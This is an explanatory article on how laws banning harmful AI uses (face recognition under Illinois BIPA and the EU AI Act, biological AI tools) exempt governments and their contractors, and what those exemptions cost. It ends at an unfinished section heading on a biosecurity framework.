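# Banning harmful AI uses for private people while exempting the state: how the exemption works and what it costs

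## What does it mean to ban an AI use but exempt the state?

When governments restrict dangerous or intrusive uses of artificial intelligence (AI), they often restrict only private people and companies and exempt the state. An exemption is a clause that excludes some users or purposes from a rule that binds everyone else, and it often also covers firms and laboratories that work for the state. Such clauses appear in privacy statutes, AI laws and proposals to keep hazardous biological software away from the general public. Supporters say public safety requires them because police and armed forces must sometimes do what nobody else may. Critics answer that, of all users, the state has the most power to do harm.

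A simple case is Clearview AI, an American face recognition company that gathered more than three billion "faceprints", numerical maps of faces, from images on the internet. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software looks for the same face elsewhere online. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Clearview offered the database to private companies, wealthy individuals and police departments. The ACLU and five other groups sued in 2020 under an Illinois privacy law, and the case was settled in May 2022. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals access anywhere in the country, paid or free, with narrow exceptions. Clearview can still serve federal agencies, the agencies of states other than Illinois, and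 contractors who work for either.

Federal agencies are still signing up for Clearview. Will (2026), in *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*, reported in September that the US Interior Department intends to buy six accounts for investigators who work on missing and murdered Indigenous people, human trafficking and internet crimes against children. An investigator looking for a missing woman can have an account, but the woman's mother cannot, even though she would search the same photograph for the same reason.

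The Circuit Court of Cook County also barred Clearview from serving government employees who are not acting in an official capacity, so the exemption covers only their official work. The Illinois law behind the suit lets a company collect a faceprint if it first informs the subject in writing and obtains a written release. Nobody could obtain releases from everyone in a database as large as Clearview's, so for Clearview the consent rule is in effect a ban.

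### Four kinds of user

Most of these rules need finer categories than private and government users. Private individuals act for themselves, and no institution is answerable for them. Companies and institutions, such as a bank, a hospital or a private university, have premises that an inspector can visit and a licence or reputation to lose. Some proposals would therefore let vetted institutions use a hazardous capability while refusing it to individuals, which is known as managed access. State actors are government bodies, such as armed forces, police, intelligence services, and civil agencies like a health ministry. State-funded actors are contractors, universities, laboratories and hacking groups that a government pays or directs but that are not government bodies.

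The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, defines a "private entity" as any individual, partnership, corporation or other group, so a person with a camera and a national retailer have the same duties. The definition excludes state and local agencies. The Act exempts contractors only "when working for" such an agency. It also exempts financial institutions that are subject to federal privacy rules.

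Much of the difficulty in drafting an exemption comes from state-funded actors. A contractor may use the same staff and software to serve a police department and a shopping centre. A university laboratory may depend on defence grants but publish everything it finds. A hacking group may take instructions from an intelligence service that would deny any link to it. An exemption limited to government agencies is of little use to a government that relies on outside suppliers, but one that covers everyone who receives state funding may include a large part of the private economy.

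### Exemptions by actor and by purpose

An actor-based exemption depends on who uses the system. BIPA, for example, exempts an Illinois agency whether it scans fingerprints for a murder inquiry or for its staff canteen. A purpose-based exemption depends on what the system is used for, whoever uses it. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes military, defence and national security uses "regardless of which type of entity is carrying out those activities" (*Recital 24*).

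Cornerstone Services, an Illinois organisation that supports people with disabilities, claimed BIPA's contractor exemption when a former employee sued over its fingerprint timekeeping system. It drew between 60 and 73 per cent of its revenue from the state's Department of Human Services. In April 2026, a state appellate court ruled that a contractor with private clients can still claim the exemption, but only for conduct within the scope of its government work (Perkins Coie, *BIPA’s Government Contractor Exemption*). A federal appeals court read the clause the same way in September, ruling that a railway company could not use its contracts with Illinois public bodies to block a suit by truck drivers who say it scanned their fingerprints (Bilyk, 2026, *Truck drivers’ class action against Union Pacific proceeds*).

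A purpose-based exemption for national security would not cover Cornerstone, whatever its share of state revenue, because timekeeping at a disability service has no bearing on national security. A wholly private firm that makes software only for the army would be entirely exempt from the law. The Illinois rulings also show that the two types of exemption mix in practice. When judges ask what a contractor was doing at the time, they add a test of purpose to an actor-based exemption.

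Whether a university is exempt can depend on its legal status or on how it uses AI. *Illinois Federal Court Holds Private University Is Exempt From BIPA Regulations* (2022), by the law firm Duane Morris, describes a student's suit against DePaul, a private university, over exam software that allegedly captured students' faces. The judge dismissed the suit because DePaul qualified as a financial institution, not because it was a university. A public university using the same software would be exempt from BIPA if a court classed it as a state agency, whatever it did with the images. Under a purpose-based rule, the exemption would depend on what the software was for. *Step 2* (2024), a guide to the EU exemptions by the law firm Browne Jacobson, lists AI systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. That exemption would cover a public university's AI systems used only for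 research, but not its exam software.

An actor-based exemption is easier to apply, since an official can usually prove where they work, but it covers everything the agency does. A purpose-based exemption covers less of the agency's work and more of its private suppliers' work, and whether it applies depends on how somebody describes the purpose. EU law also distinguishes national security (the protection of the state's basic functions from grave threats) from ordinary public security, which includes most police work. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, writes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

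### Population targeting

Many of the disputed uses target people as members of a group. Population targeting means using AI to single out, reach or harm a whole population or a group within it. Its three forms differ considerably in how real they are today.

The most familiar form is selecting people for surveillance or force. Software searches records, images or movements and returns the names of people to watch, stop, detain or attack. This includes remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, usually by face, without their taking part. In a current example, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded Thomson Reuters a contract for data and analytics while the agency's investigative arm was expanding screening and "identity targeting" (Kimery, 2026, *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems*). Selection software can select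 people disproportionately from a group that nobody named, because more of the results will come from a community if the records cover it more densely than others. The state's claim to a lawful use is also strongest for selection, because somebody has to find suspects.

In mass tailored persuasion, a sender uses a model to write different messages for different people, based on what the sender knows about them, at a volume no human staff could match. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, ranks "machine-scale misinformation" with cybersecurity breaches as the gravest near-term threats from AI, though that phrase refers more to the volume of messages than to their tailoring. A health agency uses much the same technique when it adapts honest vaccination advice to each neighbourhood. A rule against mass tailored persuasion therefore has to depend on deception or intent, which are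 harder to prove than the use of a tool.

The biological form, agents aimed at particular groups, is the most speculative. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) warn that AI tools for designing biological molecules could help someone make a pathogen that affects only certain sub-populations. The tools are dual use, meaning that the same capability can speed up work on a vaccine or on a disease. As of 2023 there was no public record of anyone trying to cause harm with them, and the technical obstacles to making and delivering a biological weapon remained large. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) give examples of worrying AI capabilities for each category of hazardous research. Only one of the examples was a fully working and validated capability at the time,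 and it did not involve targeting a human group.

Policy on the biological form therefore deals with access to tools and research, long before any use. An exemption there would usually cover defensive work. Who holds the exemption would still matter, because Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced actors, such as people in state-sponsored weapons programmes or existing research facilities.

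### Four possible rules

A legislature that bans private people from one of these uses can treat the state in four ways. One is to exempt it, as Illinois did in BIPA.

A law can exempt the state on conditions. An agency might need a warrant for each search, be allowed to search only when investigating listed crimes, or have to keep a log that someone outside the agency reads. The permission might also expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Conditional exemptions range from nearly full exemptions, where the agency certifies its own compliance, to what may be close to a ban, where a judge must approve every use.

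A ban can bind the state and private people equally. Illinois came close to such a rule when an earlier text from its General Assembly required "a public agency or private entity" to write and publish a schedule for destroying biometric data, but the enacted version left out the agencies. The Clearview settlement does cover both for a limited time. For five years from May 2022, the company may not serve Illinois state or local agencies, including police, or private entities in Illinois. Even a rule worded the same for everyone can be harder for police to follow, because a bank can ask its customers to consent to a face scan, but a detective can't realistically ask an unidentified suspect.

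A law can also restrict the state more tightly than anyone else. It might let a shop use face recognition on customers who agree to it but forbid the police to use it at all. Much constitutional law has this shape. The US Bill of Rights, for example, restrains government and leaves private conduct mostly to ordinary statutes. The usual reason is that a government can imprison or deport people, and they can't switch to a competitor.

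### What counts as a cost

An exemption can cause harm beyond what an agency does on purpose. Officials can abuse it by doing what the ban was meant to prevent, whether as policy or because one officer wants to look up a former partner. The exempt purpose can also expand, so that a tool a parliament allowed against terrorism is used in shoplifting cases. Computer Weekly reports this worry about the EU law, that governments could "invoke national security to introduce otherwise prohibited systems".

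An AI capability that the state keeps under the exemption may reach the private users the ban was supposed to stop. Thieves can steal it, a contractor can resell it, or an employee can take the knowledge to a new job.

Exempting the state also reduces what the public knows, an effect that is easier to overlook. Under BIPA, a private company must publish its schedule for keeping and destroying biometric data. People can sue it for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and lawsuits bring out documents. An agency outside the Act doesn't have to publish a schedule and can't be sued under it, so unless another law fills the gap, the public learns less about how often the technology fails and on whom. Exemptions can also weaken treaties, because a government that keeps a use for itself has a weak case for asking other governments to give it up,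 and the secrecy around its own programme makes it harder for anyone to check compliance.

Banning a use for everyone, including the state, can also do harm. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, as Will notes, estimates that about 4,200 cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people remain unsolved. If face recognition would solve some of them, a ban without an exemption leaves those families without an answer. Researchers who are barred from studying a biological threat cannot prepare a defence against it. Governments also fear that restraint will let rivals take the lead in AI. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it, arguing that leads in AI vanish within months and don't justify giving up lasting safeguards. That argument concerns deregulation in general, so a person could accept all of it and still want the army exempt from rules that bind companies.

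Applying a ban to the state also carries a political risk. A bill that binds the intelligence services may fail where one that exempts them would pass, leaving private users unregulated as well.

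## How do AI laws and bills write the exemption?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to the state except where a clause exempts it. Most of its duties fall on "providers", who develop and supply AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. Both definitions include public authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, give the example of an authority that builds its own software to predict fraud among recipients of household allowances. Under the Act, that authority puts an AI system into service just as a company would.

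Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring. A legislature can exempt the state from such a ban in two ways. It can remove a system from the scope of the whole law, so that none of the law's duties apply, or it can write an exception into the ban itself, which leaves the other duties in place. EU lawmakers removed military and intelligence work from the Act's scope but gave the police narrower exceptions with conditions.

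Public bodies that break a ban may also pay less than companies. A company risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for EU institutions is €1.5 million, and each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies.

### Military, defence and national security

The broadest exemption is Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full. It excludes AI systems that public bodies or private firms supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for these purposes. An American company could therefore run an AI system in the United States and send the results to a European army without coming under the Act.

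Recital 24, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, gives different reasons for exempting military and national security uses. Armed forces are subject to public international law, which lawmakers considered the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and intelligence services have their own national rules.

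The word "exclusively" restricts suppliers more than it restricts agencies. A company that sells one face recognition system to both police forces and intelligence services has to comply with the Act, because police work is not an excluded purpose. The Act still does not apply to an intelligence service's use of that system, or of a product designed for shops. But if a police force borrows an army system, the Act applies while the police use it, and they have to make sure that it complies.

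Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher in data protection and security law, expects the market to limit the exemption's effect. Intelligence agencies may lack the money and staff to develop AI without industry, Vogiatzoglou writes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). A supplier that also has police customers would need a separate product solely for national security to benefit from the exemption, and that product might not be profitable. This argument is persuasive for suppliers' duties, such as the requirements on accuracy and security, but weaker for bans on particular uses. The ban on live face recognition applies only to use, so a supplier can sell a compliant system to an intelligence service, which can then use it in ways that the Act forbids to the police.

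The exemption's scope therefore depends largely on what counts as national security. The EU's highest court includes the fight against terrorism. The European Commission notes that the court does not include road safety or the administration of justice. The Commission adds that the Act covers all police work to prevent or investigate crime, including work against threats to public security. The Act also covers Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

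The court distinguishes national security from public security by the seriousness and timing of the threat. A threat to national security must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime. Terrorism can fall under both. A developer can hardly apply this test when it puts a product on the market, because nobody yet knows which threat the customer will face. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a European Center for Not-for-Profit Law position paper from the negotiations, similarly argued that developers will not build one system for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat.

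Article 2(3) sets no procedure for checking a government's claim that a use concerns national security. Until somebody brings a case to court, the Commission and national authorities must enforce the exemption's limits, and some national authorities may be stricter than others.

Article 2(4) separately exempts public authorities of non-EU countries and international organisations when they use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members. The exemption can extend to private firms that a foreign government entrusts with such work. Unlike the national security clause, it applies only if the foreign partner provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, object that an agency that wants a partner's help may end up judging that partner's safeguards.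 The Act assigns the assessment to the authorities that supervise AI in policing and justice, so how strong the objection is depends on how independent those authorities are.

### La Quadrature du Net and the private contractor

In 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited how far a government can use national security to escape EU law. The case, *La Quadrature du Net*, concerned national laws that made telephone and internet companies process data about their customers' communications for security purposes. The treaty leaves national security to the member states, so governments could argue that EU privacy law did not apply.

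The court held that a national security purpose cannot by itself "render EU law inapplicable". It then based its analysis on who was handling the data. The EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications covers everything that telecommunications companies do with personal data, including what a government orders them to do, so such orders fall within EU law. If a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on the companies, the directive does not apply and national law mainly governs.

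The distinction mattered in a companion case, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights summarises in *CJEU Case C-623/17 / Judgment*. The court ruled that a state may not require telecommunications companies to send everyone's traffic and location data indiscriminately to its intelligence agencies. It could not have decided this if the national security purpose had put the companies' work outside EU law.

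Article 2(3) of the AI Act makes no such distinction. It exempts a private company that analyses faces for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that the Act therefore departs from the ruling, and that the ruling prevails because the court's case law has the rank of primary law, above ordinary legislation. Member states had tried to insert a similar clause into a draft regulation on electronic privacy in 2021. Vogiatzoglou reads both clauses as attempts by the governments to recover what they had lost in court.

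The judgment can also be used to defend the Act. The court compared the electronic privacy directive with an older data protection directive, which excluded security work "regardless of the person carrying out those operations". In 2006, the court had accepted that, under this older wording, the directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government for counter-terrorism. The AI Act's wording is much closer to that of the older directive. Lawmakers were free to write a broader exclusion into a different law if the court based its 2020 ruling on the text of one directive, but perhaps not if it applied a general limit on what governments can remove from EU law.

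Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the ruling that the treaty did not require lawmakers to exempt national security. The judgment supports this well because it applies EU law to companies that act for security purposes. Whether the treaty forbids the exemption is a harder question, and only the court can settle it.

The ruling still matters for contractors, even if the AI Act's exemption is valid. EU data protection law has its own national security exclusion, which Vogiatzoglou reads as covering only purely governmental activity. If an intelligence service's AI relies on personal data that an internet provider collected, data protection law may apply even though the AI Act does not. A contractor could then be exempt from the ban on live face recognition but still need a legal basis for processing the facial data.

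The court's approach protects people when the state works through a telecommunications company, but much less clearly when an intelligence service buys a surveillance tool and operates it alone. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, propose that EU law should apply according to who is affected by the surveillance rather than who carries it out. Under that test, people would have the same protection whether an intelligence service searched their phones itself or through a company. The proposal would also remove the incentive to bring surveillance in-house to avoid EU law, but governments that resisted the 2020 ruling would probably resist this proposal even more.

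### The police exceptions

The Act covers police, and one of its bans applies only to law enforcement. Article 5(1)(h) forbids using "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Typically, this means a camera that compares people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past.

The ban has three exceptions. Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may act to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also locate or identify people suspected of serious crimes listed in an annex to the Act.

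A member state must pass a law permitting some or all of the exceptions before its police can use them, so in a country without such a law the ban is complete. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. As a rule, a judge or an independent administrative authority must then approve the use in advance, and only if it is necessary and proportionate. The police must notify the supervisory authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes annual reports from aggregated data, without operational details such as camera locations.

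Examples from the European Commission show how narrow the exceptions are meant to be. In one, police park a van with face recognition cameras outside a football stadium, using a watchlist that mixes suspected burglars and fraudsters with people of interest to intelligence services and vulnerable people with mental health problems. Some people on the watchlist might justify a live search, but the use is unlawful because the watchlist is not specific enough and has no link to the match. In another, police look for a burglar in one neighbourhood over one weekend, using pictures based on witnesses' descriptions. Although this search is targeted and brief, it is still unlawful if the offence is not on the list annexed to the law.

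Apart from its exceptions, the ban does not cover installing cameras capable of face recognition, even near places of worship or doctors' offices, as long as nobody uses them for indiscriminate identification. It also does not cover searches of recorded footage, though for a protester a search the next morning may differ little from a live one. The Commission gives the example of police identifying the organiser of an unannounced protest by comparing recorded video with photographs from social media. The Act does not forbid this, although the European Court of Human Rights found similar conduct disproportionate in a Russian case.

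Searches of recordings instead fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which permits a use but attaches duties to it. Lawmakers postponed those duties in 2026, and they will apply to biometrics and law enforcement from 2 December 2027, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate adaptation deadline of 2 August 2030. Data protection law still applies in the meantime.

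The high-risk rules also contain concessions to the police. An authority can allow a system into use before it has passed the usual conformity assessment in exceptional situations, including some that concern public security, but the assessment must follow. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* object that police and migration authorities will not have to reveal whether they use high-risk AI. The right to complain about a system is of little use to people who do not know it exists.

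Ireland and Denmark may also decline to apply the ban on live police use, because it rests partly on justice and home affairs law and both countries have treaty opt-outs in parts of that area. Other member states can adopt stricter rules than the Act's but not looser ones.

### How governments negotiated the exemptions

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had a much smaller exemption, for AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". When member governments negotiated the proposal in the Council, Slovenia, which was then the chair, added exclusions for national security and scientific research in a compromise text.

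The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and several digital rights groups opposed the change. They argued that the Act regulated the quality and sale of AI systems, an EU matter, and not national security policy. They also found the military exemption vague. It was unclear, for example, whether it would cover a peacekeeping force that used face and emotion recognition on civilians. They proposed limiting the military exemption to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Under their proposal, any national security exemption would have left EU law in force wherever it already applied to a state's activity.

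The final text instead broadened the exemptions. It added "defence" to the military exemption, kept the one for national security, and extended both to private entities. The broader wording settled some of the groups' questions, mostly by leaving fewer uses in doubt.

The main account of how the police exceptions were negotiated comes from the journalists' group Investigate Europe, which examined more than 100 documents, including records of meetings of member states' ambassadors. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems*, France led the effort to let police and border agencies use remote biometric identification in public, with support from Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria. France and others also wanted police and immigration authorities to be free to use emotion recognition,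 and Greece sought live biometric analysis of citizens, refugees and asylum seekers in public spaces.

The European Parliament had pushed for a complete ban on live biometric surveillance. Alexandra Geese, a Green member who took part in the negotiations, told Computer Weekly that the Council weakened the list of bans in the final stages and even afterwards. She still defended the Act, because without it the EU would have had no way to hold the AI industry to account. Lawmakers who wanted rules for companies needed governments' votes in the Council, so they accepted weaker rules for governments.

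Experts disagree about how much the exemptions will matter in practice. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects them to have little effect, while others fear for vulnerable groups with little power to complain. There is little evidence yet either way. The bans took effect in February 2025, and fines became possible that August. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a year after the bans began, no authority had announced that it had enforced them against a public body or a company.

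### Private individuals

The Act exempts armies, and it hardly binds private individuals either. Article 2(10) frees people from deployers' duties when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity", and the definition of a deployer also excludes them.

The AI Act's exemption covers only activity that is both personal and non-professional. A householder who uses face recognition to watch the front door qualifies, even if the law requires some of the footage to go to the police. A freelance journalist who uses the same software for work does not, and neither does somebody acting on behalf of a company. The European Commission also holds that a criminal act is never purely personal, even when the offender gains nothing from it. Breaching data protection or consumer law does not remove the exemption, but the person remains liable under that law.

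Constantino and van der Linden defend exempting private use, since policing what people do with software at home would invade their privacy. EU law already lets people keep a private address book without data protection duties. But private use can also cause harm. Their examples include a voice assistant that records a visitor who doesn't know about it and a person who posts AI-made content to spread an urban myth. That person might reach a large audience and still have no duties under the Act if the posts are neither professional nor criminal.

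The Act controls private individuals mainly through suppliers. A company that sells emotion recognition for home use must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but its customers have no duties. A mother who used a face search engine to look for her missing daughter would not be breaking the Act, but the company behind the engine could not lawfully build its database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview AI did. This approach depends on regulators being able to reach a supplier, so it offers less protection against someone who builds a tool at home or downloads one from an anonymous source.

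The Act also excludes AI built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. A laboratory may therefore study how people respond to subliminal AI messages, although a company could not use harmful techniques of that kind on its customers. The exclusion does not cover product testing under real-world conditions. A city that wants to try out face recognition on volunteers in its streets during carnival has to comply with the Act or use one of its special testing schemes.

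### What changed in 2026

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these exemptions. The amending regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes other parts of Article 2 but not the clauses on national security or foreign authorities. The clause on personal use also remains in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of 30 July, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

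The regulation added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both apply to suppliers and deployers, but a supplier of a general image generator breaches them only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the supplier has not taken adequate precautions.

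The exception to the ban on child abuse material works differently from the others in the Act. It applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had legal authority for an act that would otherwise be a crime, and it does not name the police. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives two examples: authorities that generate such material to investigate crime, and testers who check whether an AI system can be made to produce it. The exception therefore depends on purpose and is open to some private people, but its extent depends on each country's criminal law. The ban on intimate images has no equivalent exception for investigators.

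National criminal law may decide whether the new EU bans apply to a private person, despite the exclusion for personal use. Suppose a man makes a fake nude image of his neighbour at home and shows it to nobody. He has no professional purpose, so he appears not to be a deployer, and the ban on use would not apply to him. But under the Commission's 2025 interpretation, the Act covers him if making the image is a crime in his country. Otherwise, the ban probably binds only the supplier of the software.

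### One face recognition system, seven uses

To see how the clauses combine, suppose a company sells software that identifies people from live or recorded video, and all its customers use it in the same European city.

| User and purpose | Ban on live identification | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Householder watching the front door | Does not apply | No deployer duties under the Act; the seller still has duties |
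| Supermarket looking for known shoplifters on its own account | Does not apply | High-risk duties from December 2027; data protection law now |
| Supermarket doing the same at the request of the police | Applies, with no exception for shoplifting | Data protection law |
| Police scanning a crowd live | Applies, unless an exception and its conditions are met | High-risk duties from December 2027 for permitted uses; data protection law now |
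| Police searching recorded footage | Does not apply | High-risk duties from December 2027; data protection law now |
| Intelligence service gathering intelligence | Does not apply | Outside the Act; national law and human rights law |
| Private contractor doing that work for the service | Does not apply | Outside the Act for this task; EU data protection law may apply |

The Act restricts live face recognition more tightly for the police than for shops. A supermarket may use it to look for shoplifters without breaching Article 5, but the police may not, either directly or through the supermarket. The Clearview settlement does the opposite and favours government users.

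The AI Act restricts live face recognition by police more than by shops, but much of the restraint on shops comes from data protection law. The Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket that it could not use live face recognition against shoplifters without customers' explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. A French court stopped a trial of face recognition at the entrances of two schools, partly because badges could have controlled entry less intrusively. Regulators in France and Spain objected to similar systems at football grounds.

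Whether the Act covers a contractor depends on the task. A security firm that scans a railway station for an intelligence service is outside the Act. If the same firm scans the station for the police, even with the same cameras, the ban applies, and the police remain responsible as the deployer because the firm acts on their behalf and under their control.

Under the contractor exemption in Illinois's biometric privacy law, a firm that scans faces for the police avoids duties it would have if it scanned them for a shop. The supermarket in the EU example instead loses a freedom when it acts for the police. In both places the contractor takes on the legal position of the agency it serves, which helps the contractor only if the law is more lenient towards the state than towards private firms.

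### Exemptions outside the EU

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its negotiators struggled with the same exemption. According to Constantino and van der Linden, an early alternative draft would have let each country choose its own approach. A December 2023 draft exempted only activities that protect "essential" national security interests, and required even those to be consistent with international law, including human rights law.

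The treaty as adopted in 2024 also has a broad national security exemption, in Article 3. Writing on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou finds it especially hard to justify because the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, does not exclude national security. The AI treaty does include a reminder of governments' existing human rights obligations. This matters because every EU member state is a party to the human rights convention and remains liable under it when an intelligence service uses AI unlawfully.

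The European Court of Human Rights can therefore review AI surveillance that the EU AI Act does not cover. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou note that the court tends to give governments more latitude on national security than on other matters. But it has also held that the term "national security" cannot go beyond its "natural meaning". An individual complaint comes after the harm, which a ban with prior authorisation is meant to prevent.

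National law can fill part of the gap. In the Netherlands, the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 binds the intelligence services. Constantino and van der Linden explain that the civilian service, the AIVD, may use algorithmic tools only to protect national security and the democratic legal order. It must also ensure that its data are accurate and complete and its models trustworthy. They think these duties may be close enough to the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy to make EU rules unnecessary for the Dutch services. They worry instead about countries whose intelligence services have a poor record, because the exemption applies there on the same terms.

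The exemption matters less in much of the world because few of the rules are binding. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other places that host no leading AI developer in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI were in binding law. The prohibitions among those provisions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities.

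That difference affects how a legislature would exempt the state. A ban on a use can exempt the police officer or intelligence analyst who uses the system. A rule about a model's capabilities applies earlier, when someone builds or releases the model. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is of this second type. According to Schwab and colleagues, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and imposes duties related to catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. The threshold does not depend on who later uses the model. Whether such a law binds the state depends on whether its definition of a developer includes a government laboratory or a public university, and on whether a federal contract can override the duties.

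### Silence and express exemption

A law can also leave the state free without an exemption. The EU's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and educational institutions. No clause exempts the police, but the European Commission concludes that officers may use software to scan a football crowd for signs of aggression, because the fans are not at work or at school. The use counts as high-risk, but Article 5 does not prohibit it. A private stadium operator could rely on the same gap, but could not have relied on an exemption for the police alone.

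An express exemption is easier to find and challenge than one that exists only because a ban doesn't cover what the police do. Opponents of Article 2(3) could propose other wording, and a court can ask whether a given use meets its conditions, whereas an unwritten exemption has no conditions to enforce. The Illinois biometric law's exemption is express because it names the agencies it leaves out.

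If a law imposes duties on anyone who develops or uses a system, and its definitions are broad enough to include public bodies, an agency is bound unless a clause exempts it. The EU AI Act treats welfare offices and city councils this way. A narrower definition, such as one limited to companies, would leave the same offices free without mentioning them. To find out whether a law exempts the state, a reader therefore has to check the definitions and the limits of each ban as well as the list of exemptions.

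## How would dangerous capabilities be limited to approved institutions?

Managed access keeps a capability from people who might misuse it, whereas a ban on a use depends on catching those who break it. Three American designs from 2026 control access at different points. A group of researchers would restrict the data that developers need to train hazardous biological models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, would have developers screen the users of finished biological tools. An executive order lets the federal government examine the most capable general-purpose models before other organisations receive them.

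None of the three contains a clause exempting the state from a ban. A government can still end up with more access than private users if it runs the checks or receives the capability first.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

AI models for biology learn from data on genes, proteins and organisms, and leaving out some of that data may keep them from acquiring dangerous skills. The developers of two large models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on many viruses, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, take these results as early evidence for controlling data. But when some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out, its predictions about human viruses improved. Anyone who can get such data may therefore be able to undo a developer's precaution.

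The proposal sorts newly produced pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on how much the data would probably help an AI model learn to predict or design more dangerous pathogens. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | Data | Condition of access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None; monitoring is optional | None |
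| BDL-1 | General data on a broad class of viruses | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits that make viruses dangerous to people | Approval of the use | Work inside a secure computing environment |
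| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening | Facial recognition of users, records of where data came from |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and staff would check the results for hazards before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY, but such services have not yet hosted large AI training runs. For the most hazardous data, the operator would also keep the trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

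Approval would start with the scientist in charge classifying a project's data before collecting any. A committee at the institution or in the region would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules and review the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal rulings to an independent body.

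This structure responds to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US agency and the world's largest funder of basic research. NIH committees control access to human genetic data and can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or hostile to particular research topics, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues want a regulator that is neither the scientists' patron nor their adversary.

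An independent board with an appeals process would restrain how the government regulates other people's access to dangerous capabilities, but perhaps not how it uses them itself. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover all scientists, but they don't discuss military or intelligence laboratories. If Congress added a defence exemption like the one in the EU AI Act, an army laboratory could collect BDL-4 data without applying to the Board.

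The criteria are also still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policies that rely on scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They say the Board would turn the definitions into objective rules, listing the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong at each level. They also accept that the levels may need revision, because some models already make relevant predictions from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect.

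The rules would cover only new data, so data that is already public would stay public. Other countries would need similar rules, because a dataset posted abroad is available everywhere.

### NTI's framework for biological tools

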